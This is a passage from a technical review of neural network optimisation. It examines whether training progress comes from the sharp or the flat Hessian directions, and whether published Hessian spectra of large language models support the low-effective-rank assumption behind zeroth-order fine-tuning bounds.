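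Under Dom-SGD the loss stopped falling, and over a long run it rose slowly. Under Bulk-SGD it fell as fast as under ordinary SGD, although the projection discarded most of each update. The parameters moved away from the switching point about as fast under Bulk-SGD as under SGD, but stayed close to it under Dom-SGD. Dom-SGD also stalled with the more common cross-entropy loss and in two standard image networks, VGG11 and ResNet8.

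At the switch, training accuracy was only about 53% for the convolutional network and 69% for the transformer, so both still had much to learn.

However, the bulk subspace contains nearly all the dimensions of parameter space. In a ten-class network with 100,000 parameters, it has 99,990. The success of Bulk-SGD therefore shows that training can succeed without the ten sharpest directions, but it doesn't show that training uses all the others.

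### A valley with two parameters

A gradient can point almost entirely in a direction that brings no progress. For example, consider gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.02 on the loss ½(100x² + 0.01y²), at x = 0.1 and y = 10. The gradient is (100x, 0.01y), or (10, 0.1), so 99.99% of its squared length lies along x.

One step changes x from 0.1 to 0.1 − 0.02 × 10 = −0.1, and the next step changes it back. Meanwhile y falls from 10 to 9.998 and keeps shrinking. The loss starts at 1, half of it due to x and half due to y. After 5,000 steps:

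| Update | Size of x | y | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradient | 0.1 | 3.68 | 0.57 |
| x component only | 0.1 | 10 | 1.00 |
| y component only | 0.1 | 3.68 | 0.57 |

The argument from f_top fails here because it includes only the gain from slope. That gain, η‖g‖², is 2.0002 per step, about twice the total loss. The curvature penalty, ½η²gᵀHg, is 2.0000. The gain and penalty cancel exactly along x, and the remaining 0.0002 is the decrease in loss along y.

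The effective rank of this Hessian is 100.01/100, or 1.0001, almost the lowest possible value, yet all the progress is in the low-curvature direction. A low effective rank means that a few directions hold most of the curvature, but we cannot infer from it which directions training uses.

### How noise aligns the gradient

In Song and colleagues' main experiments, the learning rate was too small for the parameters to bounce between the valley walls in this way. They attribute the alignment to noise instead. When they switched the MNIST network from SGD to full-batch gradient descent, which computes the gradient on all the training examples, the alignment dropped from near 1 to near 0 almost at once. The reverse switch had the opposite effect. Larger batches weakened the alignment, and adding artificial noise to full-batch training strengthened it.

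Despite the difference in alignment, SGD and full-batch gradient descent followed nearly the same path through parameter space when started from the same point with the same learning rate. Full-batch training did this with almost no dominant component, which suggests that the component is not responsible for learning.

The noisy valley described earlier, with curvature 1,000 along x and 1 along y, shows the mechanism. At (0, 0.5), with a learning rate of 0.0001, one SGD step moves x to ±0.005. The curvature along x is so high that the full gradient there is (±5, 0.5), with 99% of its squared length along x. Full-batch gradient descent would shrink x by 10% per step and stay near the floor, but in SGD, noise displaces x again at every step.

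The pushes and the pull back towards the floor soon balance. At that point y is still about 0.5, and the average gain along x and the average penalty, including the effect of noise, are both about 0.013 per step. Progress along y is only 0.000025 per step, but nothing cancels it. Dom-SGD removes this y component from each update and keeps only the x component, whose effects cancel on average.

This also explains why Gur-Ari and colleagues found high alignment even though they measured the gradient on the whole training set. Using all the examples removes noise from the measurement, but SGD had already pushed the parameters up the valley wall.

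### The edge of stability

With a large learning rate η, the gradient can align with the dominant subspace even without noise. This happens at the edge of stability, which training reaches through a rise in sharpness called progressive sharpening. There, the sharpness hovers around 2/η, the threshold for divergence on a quadratic loss. The parameters oscillate along the sharpest directions, but training usually doesn't diverge, and the loss continues to fall, though unevenly.

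A quadratic loss has constant curvature, so it can only illustrate the threshold. In the two-parameter example above, the learning rate of 0.02 is at that threshold, since it equals 2/100. In a network, growing oscillations carry the parameters into regions where the sharpness is lower, and the oscillations then shrink. This feedback is called self-stabilisation.

Song and colleagues trained the MNIST network with full-batch gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.1, which gives a sharpness threshold of 20. As the sharpness reached this threshold, the alignment jumped to nearly 1. From step 2,500, they again kept only the dominant or only the bulk component of each update. The loss stalled with the dominant component but fell normally with the bulk component. However, bulk-only training pushed the sharpness well above 20, which suggests that the dominant component helps limit the curvature.

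The dominant component also did not reduce the loss under momentum and Adam, although updates from these optimisers are less aligned with the dominant subspace. For Adam on MNIST, the dominant component made up between 5% and 50% of the update's length.

To compare optimisers, Song and colleagues defined an effective learning rate for each subspace, which is how far an update moves against the gradient there, relative to the gradient's size. These are the averages for the transformer over its first 1,000 steps of full-batch training:

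| Optimiser | Dominant subspace | Bulk subspace |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 0.0070 | 0.0828 |
| Adam without momentum | 0.0325 | 0.4672 |
| Adam with momentum | 0.0004 | 2.6639 |

Momentum adds up past gradients, so components that keep changing sign cancel while consistent ones accumulate. Optimisers with higher effective learning rates in the bulk subspace also trained faster. This is only a correlation across a few optimisers, but it fits the view that useful movement is in the flat directions.

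### The edge of stability in language models

Measuring the sharpness of a large language model takes a lot of compute. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) used a measure that takes less, called critical sharpness. They find the smallest learning rate at which a step in the optimiser's current update direction would raise the loss, then divide 2 by that learning rate. This usually takes five or six runs of the model.

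For gradient descent on a quadratic loss, critical sharpness equals gᵀHg/‖g‖². This is a weighted average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, where each weight is the share of the squared gradient norm along that eigenvector. It therefore equals the ordinary sharpness only if the gradient points along the sharpest direction.

In small image classifiers trained on full batches, ordinary sharpness rose steadily from early in training, while critical sharpness stayed almost constant and then jumped to the edge-of-stability threshold. This matches Song and colleagues' account, in which a noiseless gradient stays in the bulk subspace until training reaches the edge of stability. With smaller batches, both measures rose gradually from the start, as expected if noise moves the gradient out of the bulk subspace earlier.

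Kalra and colleagues also trained GPT-style transformers on web text with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the parameters slightly at each step. Because Adam scales each parameter's step separately, the relevant sharpness is that of a rescaled Hessian, and its threshold is about 38/η for a typical momentum of 0.9. The rescaled sharpness fell while the learning rate warmed up, stayed at the threshold while the rate was constant, and rose again as the rate decayed, so these language models did train at the edge of stability.

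The evidence for larger models is weaker. In saved checkpoints of the open model OLMo-2 7B, critical sharpness dropped early in training and then rose through the rest of pre-training, which covered 4 trillion tokens. This looks like progressive sharpening, but it doesn't establish that the model was at the edge of stability, because the falling learning rate was raising the threshold. Critical sharpness can also rise without any change in the Hessian if the updates turn towards sharper directions. Kalra and colleagues didn't restrict updates to either subspace, so their results don't show which directions a model of this size learns in.

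### When dominant updates raise the loss

Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, worked out the theory for quadratic losses with random gradient noise. Let cᵢ be the distance from the minimum along eigenvector i, λᵢ the eigenvalue and κᵢ² the variance of the noise. For an update confined to one subspace, the loss falls on average only if the learning rate is below

2Σλᵢ²cᵢ² / (Σλᵢ³cᵢ² + Σλᵢκᵢ²)

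where the sums run over the eigenvectors in that subspace. In the noisy valley at (0.005, 0.5), this limit is about 0.00002 for steps along x and 1 for steps along y. The learning rate of 0.0001 lies between them, so on average a step along x alone raises the loss and a step along y alone lowers it.

The paper proves that such a gap between the two limits exists at almost any level of alignment, provided that the dominant eigenvalues are far enough above the bulk and the loss is still well above its minimum. It also shows that when alignment is low, steps above a critical size increase it and smaller steps reduce it. Alignment that is almost complete falls at any step size. With large enough steps, alignment therefore settles in a band just below 1, which moves closer to 1 as the dominant eigenvalues grow relative to the bulk.

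If the noise is equally strong in every direction and the learning rate is small, the long-run share of the squared gradient in the dominant subspace is about the dominant eigenvalues' share of the trace. With ten eigenvalues of 1 and a billion eigenvalues of one millionth, that share would be only 1%. Under these conditions, a high share would be good evidence that the bulk adds little to the effective rank.

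But Xinyan Li and colleagues found that gradient noise in real networks is concentrated in the sharp directions, which raises alignment regardless of how much the bulk contributes to the trace. Real training also stops long before the flattest directions reach this long-run state. An f_top close to 1 is therefore compatible with either a low or a high effective rank.

### Scaling the two subspaces separately

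If progress comes from the bulk subspace, larger steps there should speed up training. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BSFA*, tested this on a two-layer transformer by separately scaling the dominant and bulk components of the update from step 4,000. Scaling the dominant component barely affected training speed, but enlarging it caused more loss spikes. Tripling the bulk component made training much faster, whereas tripling both components made training diverge.

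The Bulk-Space-Filtration-Accelerator (BSFA) shrinks the dominant component of each update and enlarges the bulk component. On two image classifiers, halving the dominant component and quadrupling the bulk component reduced the training needed to reach the same test accuracy from 200 passes through the data to 50. Language models of 72 and 134 million parameters needed about half as many steps with BSFA as with AdamW.

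Each step takes slightly longer, so the saving in time is smaller than the saving in steps. Training the 72-million-parameter model took 5.9 hours with BSFA and 10.7 with AdamW. AdamW took 9.3 hours when it used larger batches that brought its memory use to about the same level as BSFA's. BSFA also reached a slightly lower loss. Storing the dominant directions raised memory use from 10.2 to 18.2 gigabytes per GPU, although a compressed version needed 11.5.

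The language model results are less direct evidence about the Hessian. Computing its top eigenvectors would be too slow, so Zhou and colleagues estimate the dominant subspace separately for each block of parameters. They use the directions in which recent updates varied most, reasoning that updates oscillate most along sharp directions. In the small transformer, this estimate closely matched the true dominant subspace.

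Removing the dominant component is riskier than shrinking it. In *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions*, Zakarin and Singh (2025) ran Bulk-SGD from the first step on small networks. At low learning rates, its test accuracy was usually close to SGD's. But at a learning rate of 0.1, with the 20 sharpest directions removed, a fully connected network reached 20% to 33% on CIFAR-10, compared with 41% for SGD.

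Bulk-SGD sped up training when Zakarin and Singh switched to it after 6,000 steps of SGD and raised the learning rate, but the loss later became unstable. In the unstable runs, the sharpness kept rising instead of levelling off, and the gradient grew when it would normally shrink. Updates in the dominant subspace may not lower the loss directly, but they seem to let the rest of the update keep lowering it.

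### Another "bulk", where training fails

*Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (Belrose and Scherlis, 2024) reports that a network confined to "the bulk" could not learn. This seems to be the opposite result, but the paper defines the bulk using a different matrix, the training Jacobian, which describes how a tiny change in each initial parameter would alter each final parameter. Its singular values are the factors by which training stretches or shrinks small differences between starting points.

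They computed this matrix for a network with 4,810 parameters that classifies small images of digits. About 3,000 singular values were very close to 1, so training left differences along the corresponding directions almost unchanged. They call the span of these directions the bulk. Changes along these directions had almost no effect on the network's predictions for ordinary test images.

The two-parameter valley shows how the definitions differ. Add a third parameter z that doesn't affect the loss at all, and run gradient descent for 10,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.01:

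| Parameter | Curvature | Singular value | In the Hessian's bulk? | In the Jacobian's bulk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 100 | 0 | No | No |
| y | 0.01 | 0.37 | Yes | No |
| z | 0 | 1 | Yes | Yes |

Training in the Hessian's bulk works because it includes y. Training in the Jacobian's bulk fails because it contains only z.

Real networks can have many directions like y. In the digit network, removing a ten-dimensional dominant subspace would leave a Hessian bulk of 4,800 dimensions. If the Jacobian's bulk has 3,000 dimensions, at least 1,800 of the Hessian bulk's dimensions lie outside it. So the two findings are compatible if learning happens in directions that are flatter than the outliers but still affect the network's output. Testing this would require computing both subspaces for the same network.

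Parameters can move along a direction even if its singular value is near 1. On a constant slope, for example, every starting point moves the same distance, so the differences between them stay the same as the loss falls. In this network, though, Belrose and Scherlis found that the parameters changed little along the bulk.

They also found that training worked well when restricted to about 300 of the directions with the smallest singular values, or about 1,000 of those with the largest. This suggests that learning needs far fewer dimensions than there are parameters, but many more than the ten in the dominant subspace. The experiment also differs from Bulk-SGD in that it uses information from an earlier run to fix the subspace for the whole run, whereas Song and colleagues recompute theirs at every step.

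### What defenders of the sharp directions can reply

Song and colleagues switched only after the gradient had aligned with the dominant subspace, when the rapid early gains in the sharp directions may already have been over. Zakarin and Singh switched a small MNIST network much earlier, at step 30. Dom-SGD then kept reducing the loss until about step 50, and did so faster than Bulk-SGD. The dominant subspace can therefore contribute to learning at the very beginning, but it doesn't seem necessary even then, because Bulk-SGD reached its lowest final training losses when it took over within the first 30 steps.

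Movement in the sharp directions can also reduce the loss later if the learning rate falls. In the valley with curvatures of 100 and 0.01, half of the loss comes from x oscillating across the valley. Reducing the learning rate from 0.02 to 0.01 takes x to zero in one step and halves the loss. This gain happens only once, and all further progress has to come from y. Song and colleagues kept the learning rate constant, so their experiments could not show this gain.

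The sharp directions might also affect how well a network generalises, but the evidence conflicts. When Zakarin and Singh scaled the two components separately on CIFAR-10, a larger bulk component lowered training loss, but giving more weight to the dominant component produced the best test accuracy. In a preliminary test on the full MNIST data set, Song and colleagues found that Bulk-SGD did as well as SGD on new images and that Dom-SGD did worse.

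These experiments don't rule out a weaker version of the view, that training needs only a few directions but not the sharpest ones. Song and colleagues cite work by Tao Li and others, who chose 15 dimensions from the path of an earlier training run and trained a ResNet8 on CIFAR-10 in only those dimensions without losing test accuracy. In the two-parameter valley, the same procedure would pick out something close to the flat y axis, because the parameters move furthest in that direction.

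## Is the effective rank of large language models small when measured?

Published measurements do not settle whether the effective rank is small. The largest model with enough published numbers to calculate it has 70 billion parameters, and the result is about 5 on one set of texts and about 47,000 on another. Nearly all of the gap comes from the size of a typical bulk eigenvalue, which is 0.000001 in the first case and 0.01 in the second, whereas the outlier eigenvalues are in the tens of thousands.

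### Measuring curvature without writing out the matrix

The Hessian of a 70-billion-parameter model has about 5 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store. But it is possible to multiply the Hessian H by a vector v without knowing its entries, because Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move along v. One way is to compute the gradient at two nearby points:

Hv ≈ (∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ − εv)) / 2ε

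This takes two gradient computations. The alternative is to compute the gradient once, take its inner product with v, and differentiate the result with a second backward pass. That gives Hv exactly, apart from rounding, but needs much more memory.

Hutchinson's method estimates the trace from such products. It fills v with random entries of +1 and −1 and computes vᵀHv. This multiplies each diagonal entry of H by 1 and each off-diagonal entry by +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the off-diagonal terms average to zero and the average of vᵀHv is the trace. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has eigenvalues 3 and 1 and a trace of 4. The vector (1, 1) gives 6 and (1, −1) gives 2, which average to 4.

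The Lanczos algorithm estimates the largest eigenvalues of H by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by H, which stretches the vector most along the directions of greatest curvature. At each step, the algorithm makes the new vector perpendicular to the earlier ones and adds a row and column to a small matrix that records how H acts on these vectors. The eigenvalues of this small matrix, called Ritz values, approximate those of H, and the extreme ones become accurate first.

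Stochastic Lanczos quadrature uses the same small matrix to estimate the whole spectrum. It gives each Ritz value a weight that estimates the share of H's eigenvalues near it. Ten steps produce ten Ritz values, so a histogram with ten bars represents billions of eigenvalues. The trace estimate is the number of parameters times the weighted average of the Ritz values. In exact arithmetic, this equals the Hutchinson estimate from the starting vector, so further Lanczos steps don't improve it.

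*Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) found that the other work in a Lanczos step added less than 2% to the time for the Hessian-vector product. Ten steps from one starting vector therefore take about as much compute as 20 gradient computations on the chosen data. Calculating an effective rank requires only a trace and a top eigenvalue. Estimating these with ten Hutchinson vectors and 20 Lanczos steps would take 30 Hessian-vector products, or about 60 gradient computations. The MeZO paper ruled out such a measurement in 2023 because it required too much compute, but it is now feasible for a group that can already fine-tune a model with backpropagation.

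### Where the errors come from

The step ε in the gradient difference has to balance two errors. The curvature changes between the two points, which causes an error proportional to ε², and subtracting two nearly equal gradients magnifies rounding errors in proportion to 1/ε. Granziol and Juarev estimate that the best step is between 0.001 and 0.01 in 32-bit arithmetic, with a typical error of about 0.00001 in the Hessian-vector product. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, the best step is about 0.1 and the error about 0.01.

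They tested this on Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million parameters and public training data. Clear outliers appeared only for steps between 0.0001 and 0.001. At 0.00001 and 0.01, the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix. A poorly chosen step can therefore hide the outliers that the measurement is meant to find. Calvo (2026), in *Spectral Asymptotics of Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, used exact products instead because finite differences produced spurious negative curvatures in half of the cases.

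Some of this blurring may be useful. Granziol and Juarev prove that a finite-difference estimate of curvature from three loss values on a line equals a weighted average of the true curvature between the end points. On a smooth bowl covered in fine ripples, the curvature at a single point can be very large while the average over a longer distance is small. A zeroth-order step also covers some distance, so the average may predict its effect better than the curvature at a single point. However, the effective rank of the averaged curvature depends on the distance chosen.

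Rounding also makes the Lanczos vectors lose their perpendicularity, and the algorithm then finds extra copies of the same eigenvalue, called ghosts. Correcting the vectors at every step removes the ghosts but requires storing every vector, each with as many entries as the model has parameters. *HessFormer* (Granziol, 2025), which introduced software for these measurements, found several ghosts after 25 uncorrected steps on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. For very large models, Granziol often stops at ten steps.

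A different problem with estimating the trace is that the relative error grows as the effective rank falls. For a matrix with no negative eigenvalues, the relative error of an estimate from one random vector is about √(2/p), where p is the participation ratio. If the Hessian has ten equal outlier eigenvalues and the rest are zero, p is 10 and the error is about 45%. If the rest are instead a billion eigenvalues, each one millionth the size of an outlier, p is about 102,000 and the error is about 0.4%.

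Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) prove in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* that one vector is enough for a large model, because the relative error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of parameters. The proof assumes that the average eigenvalue and the average squared eigenvalue don't depend on the model's size. If the effective rank stays small as models grow, the average eigenvalue falls towards zero relative to the largest one, and the assumption fails. Granziol relies on the same averaging effect when he uses a single vector. The method is therefore least reliable when the effective rank is small, which is what the MeZO theory predicts.

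Measuring the Hessian on a small sample of data tends to make the ratio of its trace to its largest eigenvalue too low. The Hessian of a data set is the average of the Hessians of its examples, so a random sample gives the right trace on average. But the sample's largest eigenvalue is too high on average, because some direction will look unusually sharp by chance. In Pythia-70M, Finzi and colleagues found that the largest eigenvalue and the share of negative eigenvalues both rose as they reduced the data from 1% of the training set to 0.1% and 0.01%.

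A moderate sample may be enough to avoid this. For Pythia-160M, Granziol and Juarev increased the sample from 1,000 examples to about 30,000 and saw no meaningful change in the spectrum. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, found that about 500 examples were enough to estimate the top eigenvalue while fine-tuning language models with LoRA. They used 32-bit arithmetic and kept the Lanczos vectors orthogonal. But they measured the Hessian of the LoRA parameters, whose spectrum may differ from that of the full model's Hessian.

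### Five or forty-seven thousand

Granziol's 70-billion-parameter model is a version of Meta's Llama that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on the outputs of a larger model. He ran ten Lanczos steps on a quarter of WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and on 1% of a collection of news articles. He published the Ritz values and their weights, from which the trace and the effective rank follow:

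| | Wikipedia articles | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | 21,408 | 23,686 |
| Most negative eigenvalue | −82,222 | −72,160 |
| Ritz value for the bulk | 0.0145 | 0.0000011 |
| Trace | 1.0 billion | 119,000 |
| Effective rank | 47,000 | 5 |

The outliers are similar on both sets of texts. The difference comes from the bulk, because its Ritz value is multiplied by 70 billion. On the Wikipedia articles, the average bulk eigenvalue is 0.0145, less than a millionth of the largest eigenvalue, but the bulk as a whole contributes nearly all of the trace.

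That value may be entirely rounding error. Numbers in 32-bit arithmetic have about seven significant digits, so calculations that involve an eigenvalue of 82,000 can easily be wrong by 0.01. Granziol quotes a standard limit on the rounding error in one Lanczos step, which works out at 0.0147 here, slightly more than the measured 0.0145. He thinks another random starting vector would probably have given a value near 0.000001, like the one for the news articles. But in exact arithmetic, changing the vector should move the Wikipedia trace by only about 0.02%, so a change as large as the one he expects would have to come from numerical error.

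The effective rank of 5 is no more reliable. The trace was estimated from a single random vector, so the eigenvalue of −72,160 alone gives it a standard error of about 102,000, almost as large as the trace. This makes the effective rank 5 plus or minus 4, before allowing for rounding error. For the news articles, rounding error is bounded by about 0.013 per eigenvalue, over 10,000 times the measured bulk value. Granziol considers such bounds too pessimistic, but an error of that size in the bulk would change the effective rank by nearly 40,000.

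Granziol does not claim to have settled whether the Hessian has low rank or only many nearly flat directions. He writes that in theory "quite flat and flat are very different", but that the distinction matters little for compressing a model.

He also looked at individual columns of the Hessian. In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, 99.8% of the entries in one random column had absolute values below 10⁻⁸. This doesn't show that the matrix is almost empty, because tiny entries can add up. If all the entries of a matrix with 32.8 billion rows and columns were 10⁻⁹, its largest eigenvalue would be about 33. A random column also gives almost no information about the trace, because only one of its entries lies on the diagonal.

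### Spectra without an effective rank

The other language-model spectra are less informative, because they appear mainly as plots:

| Source | Model | Published result | Can the effective rank be calculated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granziol and Juarev | 120 billion parameters | Density plot | No |
| Granziol and Juarev | Pythia-160M and Pythia-1.4B | Density plots | No |
| Finzi and colleagues | Pythia-70M | Density plots and the sum of the eigenvalues' square roots | No |

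The 120-billion-parameter model is OpenAI's gpt-oss. Granziol and Juarev measured it with ten Lanczos steps, without keeping the Lanczos vectors orthogonal, and on passages of only 64 tokens, whereas their Pythia runs used up to 2,048. They call the plot only indicative because OpenAI has not described the model's training data. The plot shows that the calculation is possible at this scale, but they report neither the trace nor the largest eigenvalue, so we cannot tell whether the effective rank is 10 or 100,000.

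Granziol and Juarev took more care with the Pythia runs. For Pythia-160M, they kept all the vectors and corrected them at every step. The spectrum of the larger Pythia-1.4B changed less as they varied the step size, which suggests that its curvature is easier to measure. However, a spectrum can be stable in this way whether its effective rank is high or low.

Finzi and colleagues studied how many bits are needed to store each parameter, which depends on the sum of the square roots of the eigenvalues. They found that the density of eigenvalues falls quickly away from zero and concluded that this sum grows more slowly than the number of parameters. If no eigenvalue is negative, dividing the sum by the square root of the largest eigenvalue gives an upper limit on the effective rank. But Pythia-70M has negative eigenvalues, which they removed by adding the size of the most negative one to every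 eigenvalue. If that shift were 1% of the largest eigenvalue, it would raise the effective rank by about 700,000, so their figures don't give a useful limit.

Their formal guarantee requires about 8,900 random vectors to estimate the sum of square roots to within 10% with 95% confidence, far more than a single run provides. They describe this requirement as far too cautious, and different vectors gave similar answers in their own tests, but the model they tested was a thousand times smaller than Granziol's.

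The spectrum also depends on the text. When Granziol fed random data to a trained language model, the outliers disappeared. With news articles, the number of outliers in a 1.5-billion-parameter model grew as he used more articles, whereas in image classifiers the number hardly changes with more data. A language model therefore has no single effective rank, and the relevant value for fine-tuning is the one measured on the fine-tuning task, with its prompt.

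*Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima* (2025) comes closer to this setting by estimating the Hessian's trace while fine-tuning language models to classify text. It reports that the trace falls under both gradient descent and zeroth-order optimisation. The trace alone doesn't determine the effective rank, which is the trace divided by the sharpness, because the sharpness may fall at the same time.

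*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) replaces Hessian-vector products with gradients. It uses the relation that Xinyan Li and colleagues studied, in which the Hessian equals the second moment of the gradients minus a residual. If the tokens are sampled from the model's own predictions, the residual averages to zero because the probabilities add to 1. The trace is then the average squared length of the gradient, which equals the trace of the true Hessian only if the model's predictions match the data.

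One could find the sharpness with less computation by treating each layer separately and ignoring the curvature that links them. This leaves the trace unchanged, because the trace depends only on the diagonal, but it can only lower the largest eigenvalue, so it makes the effective rank look too high. Granziol and Juarev found that the links are strong. They multiplied the Hessian of a 600-million-parameter Qwen model by a random vector, with and without the links between layers. The average difference was 94% of the length of the correct result. For a 1.3-billion-parameter coding model it was 121%, and the two results were on average almost perpendicular.

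### How much depends on the tail

If ten Lanczos steps can't resolve the bulk, a formula for the whole spectrum might fill the gap. Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure*, report that the eigenvalues of both image networks and language models follow a power law. In a power law, the k-th largest eigenvalue is the largest one multiplied by k⁻ˢ, for some exponent s. The effective rank is then

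1 + 2⁻ˢ + 3⁻ˢ + … + d⁻ˢ

where d is the number of parameters. The earlier example from Zhang and colleagues has s = 1. The sum is very sensitive to s:

| Exponent s | Effective rank, 1 billion parameters | Effective rank, 70 billion parameters | Share from beyond the top 1,000 eigenvalues (1 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5.5 | 5.6 | 21% |
| 1.1 | 9.3 | 9.8 | 40% |
| 1.0 | 21 | 26 | 65% |
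| 0.8 | 310 | 730 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 63,000 | 530,000 | 99.9% |

When s is above 1, the effective rank approaches a fixed limit as the model grows, so the MeZO bound is independent of the number of parameters, d. When s = 1, the effective rank grows only with the logarithm of d. When s is below 1, it grows in proportion to d¹⁻ˢ. With s = 0.5, for example, a model with 100 times as many parameters has an effective rank ten times as high. The slowdown would then depend on model size, though it would still be much smaller than in the worst case.

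An earlier paper, *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning* (2022), fitted exponents between 1.01 and 1.10 to LeNet, a small convolutional network. If the same law held for a billion parameters, the effective rank would be between 9 and 19, small enough for the MeZO explanation to work. But these exponents are close to 1, below which the effective rank grows much faster with model size, so a small error in them matters. Lowering the exponent from 1.0 to 0.8 raises the effective rank of the billion-parameter model 15-fold.

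The fits also rest mainly on the largest 1,000 or so eigenvalues, and the paper describes estimates of the near-zero ones as "very inaccurate and expensive". In a billion-parameter model, the top 1,000 would be one millionth of the spectrum. If the exponent were 1.1 for those and 0.5 for the rest, a fit to the top 1,000 would be perfect but would predict an effective rank of 9, when the true value would be about 1,000.

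Tang and colleagues report the power law in language models, but their abstract doesn't give an exponent, a trace or a largest eigenvalue. According to Granziol and Juarev, the models in that study have fewer than a billion parameters. Tang and colleagues also report that a language model's power-law structure predicts how well it generalises during training, while measures based on sharpness become nearly useless. That is a reason to study the shape of the spectrum, but it doesn't show whether the tail exponent is above or below 1.

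### Negative eigenvalues

A plain trace can be misleading when positive and negative eigenvalues cancel. Suppose a model's Hessian has ten outlier eigenvalues of 1 and a billion bulk eigenvalues, half of them +0.000001 and half −0.000001. The bulk eigenvalues sum to zero, so the trace is 10, and dividing it by the largest eigenvalue gives 10.

This cancellation doesn't occur in the traces of the theorems' bounding matrices. In this example, the matrix in the MeZO bound has a trace of at least 510, the sum of the positive eigenvalues. The matrix in the two-sided bound of Zhang and colleagues has a trace of at least 1,010, the sum of the absolute values of all the eigenvalues. A plain trace estimate would therefore suggest a slowdown 50 to 100 times smaller than the one these theorems can guarantee.

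Papyan found almost this situation in an image classifier, where the remainder part of the Hessian had mirrored positive and negative eigenvalues. The gradient-based estimate in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* omits the remainder, so in such a network it could closely match the true trace but miss most of the positive curvature.

In Granziol's 70-billion-parameter model, the most negative eigenvalue is three to four times as large in magnitude as the most positive one, so it affects the sharpness as well as the trace. For the Wikipedia articles, a two-sided bound has to use a largest absolute eigenvalue of at least 82,222 instead of 21,408, which lowers the effective rank from 47,000 to about 12,000. As in the earlier example of a growing outlier, the lower effective rank means only that the comparison is with a slower SGD.

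Large negative eigenvalues are surprising in a trained model, since they mean that the loss drops steeply away from the current parameters in some directions. Granziol and Juarev suggest that they appear because the model has not memorised the text used for the measurement. Granziol's results for Pythia-12B support this. The negative eigenvalues disappeared when he used a larger sample of the model's own training data. On text that he treats as new to the model, a larger sample shrank the whole spectrum but left large negative eigenvalues. Fine-tuning usually starts with new text, so negative curvature is probably common there.

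For a very short random step, it is correct to let negative curvature cancel positive curvature in the trace, because the loss does fall along directions that curve downwards. Over a longer step, this cancellation can be an error, because a direction that curves downwards at first may soon turn upwards. The proofs cover longer steps by bounding the Hessian throughout a region, but no published measurement of a language model estimates the trace of such a bound.

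### The evidence cited for the bound

The MeZO paper does not measure a language model's Hessian. It cites six studies of other networks and takes the number of outliers as an upper bound on the effective rank. This bound ignores what the bulk adds. For the bulk to add less than 10 to the effective rank of a 13-billion-parameter model, the average bulk eigenvalue would have to be less than one billionth of the largest eigenvalue.

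Even in the much smaller network that Ghorbani and colleagues studied, eigenvalues near zero made up almost half of the total curvature. In Granziol's model on the Wikipedia articles, the weights of the nine Ritz values outside the bulk correspond to about 50 eigenvalues. Counting outliers would therefore limit the effective rank to about 50, but the same measurements give an effective rank of 47,000. Rounding error may explain the larger figure, but counting outliers can't show that the figure is wrong.

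Later papers have mostly repeated the argument. *Achieving Dimension-Free Communication in Federated Learning via Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Zhe Li, Ying and colleagues, 2024) uses low effective rank to reduce the data that devices must exchange when they train a model together. In its method, DeComFL, devices send random seeds and measured slopes instead of full gradients, so the size of each message doesn't depend on the size of the model. The total amount of data also depends on the number of rounds, and the proof that this number is independent of model size assumes a low effective rank.

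One paper that assumes a low effective rank checks the assumption by plotting the Hessian spectrum of a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. It says the same check on a language model would take too much computation, and instead cites the similar numbers of rounds needed by models of different sizes. A low effective rank would explain that similarity, but the paper does not measure a language model's Hessian directly. In the ResNet plot, the eigenvalues are concentrated near zero, but these small eigenvalues could still contribute most of the trace.

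*Lean Clients, Full Accuracy* (2026), which combines zeroth-order training with backpropagation, again plots the spectrum of a ResNet on CIFAR-10. For language models, it cites the finding that fine-tuning changes the weights by low-rank matrices, but this concerns the rank of the weight change, not the curvature of the loss. Park and colleagues repeat that a handful of outliers limits the effective rank and describe the MeZO assumption as "already validated in prior work", citing the MeZO paper and the studies it relied on, which were of other networks.

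Some papers use a weaker condition. *Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima* says the earlier theory assumes that the Hessian's trace is much smaller than d times its largest curvature, where d is the number of parameters. This means that the effective rank is much smaller than d. Language models very probably meet this condition, since even Granziol's figure of 47,000 is less than a millionth of the number of parameters. But a 13-billion-parameter model with an effective rank of 13 million would also meet it, and under the bound MeZO could then be 13 million times slower than SGD.

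## Does training in a small random subspace show that the Hessian has low effective rank?

Because direct measurements are scarce, the case for low effective rank in language models rests partly on intrinsic dimension. Malladi and colleagues cite fine-tuning in fewer than 200 dimensions as further support for their assumption of low effective rank. Ling, Chen and colleagues (2024) adapt MeZO to federated learning, or training across many devices, in *On the Convergence of Zeroth-Order Federated Tuning for Large Language Models*. They reason in the opposite direction, writing that low effective rank "demonstrates that LLM fine-tuning can occur in a low dimensional subspace".

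We can check both inferences exactly for quadratic losses. Low effective rank does not imply a small intrinsic dimension. A small intrinsic dimension does limit the effective rank, but only if training in the subspace removes a large share of the loss, and d90 doesn't measure that share.

### How much a random subspace captures

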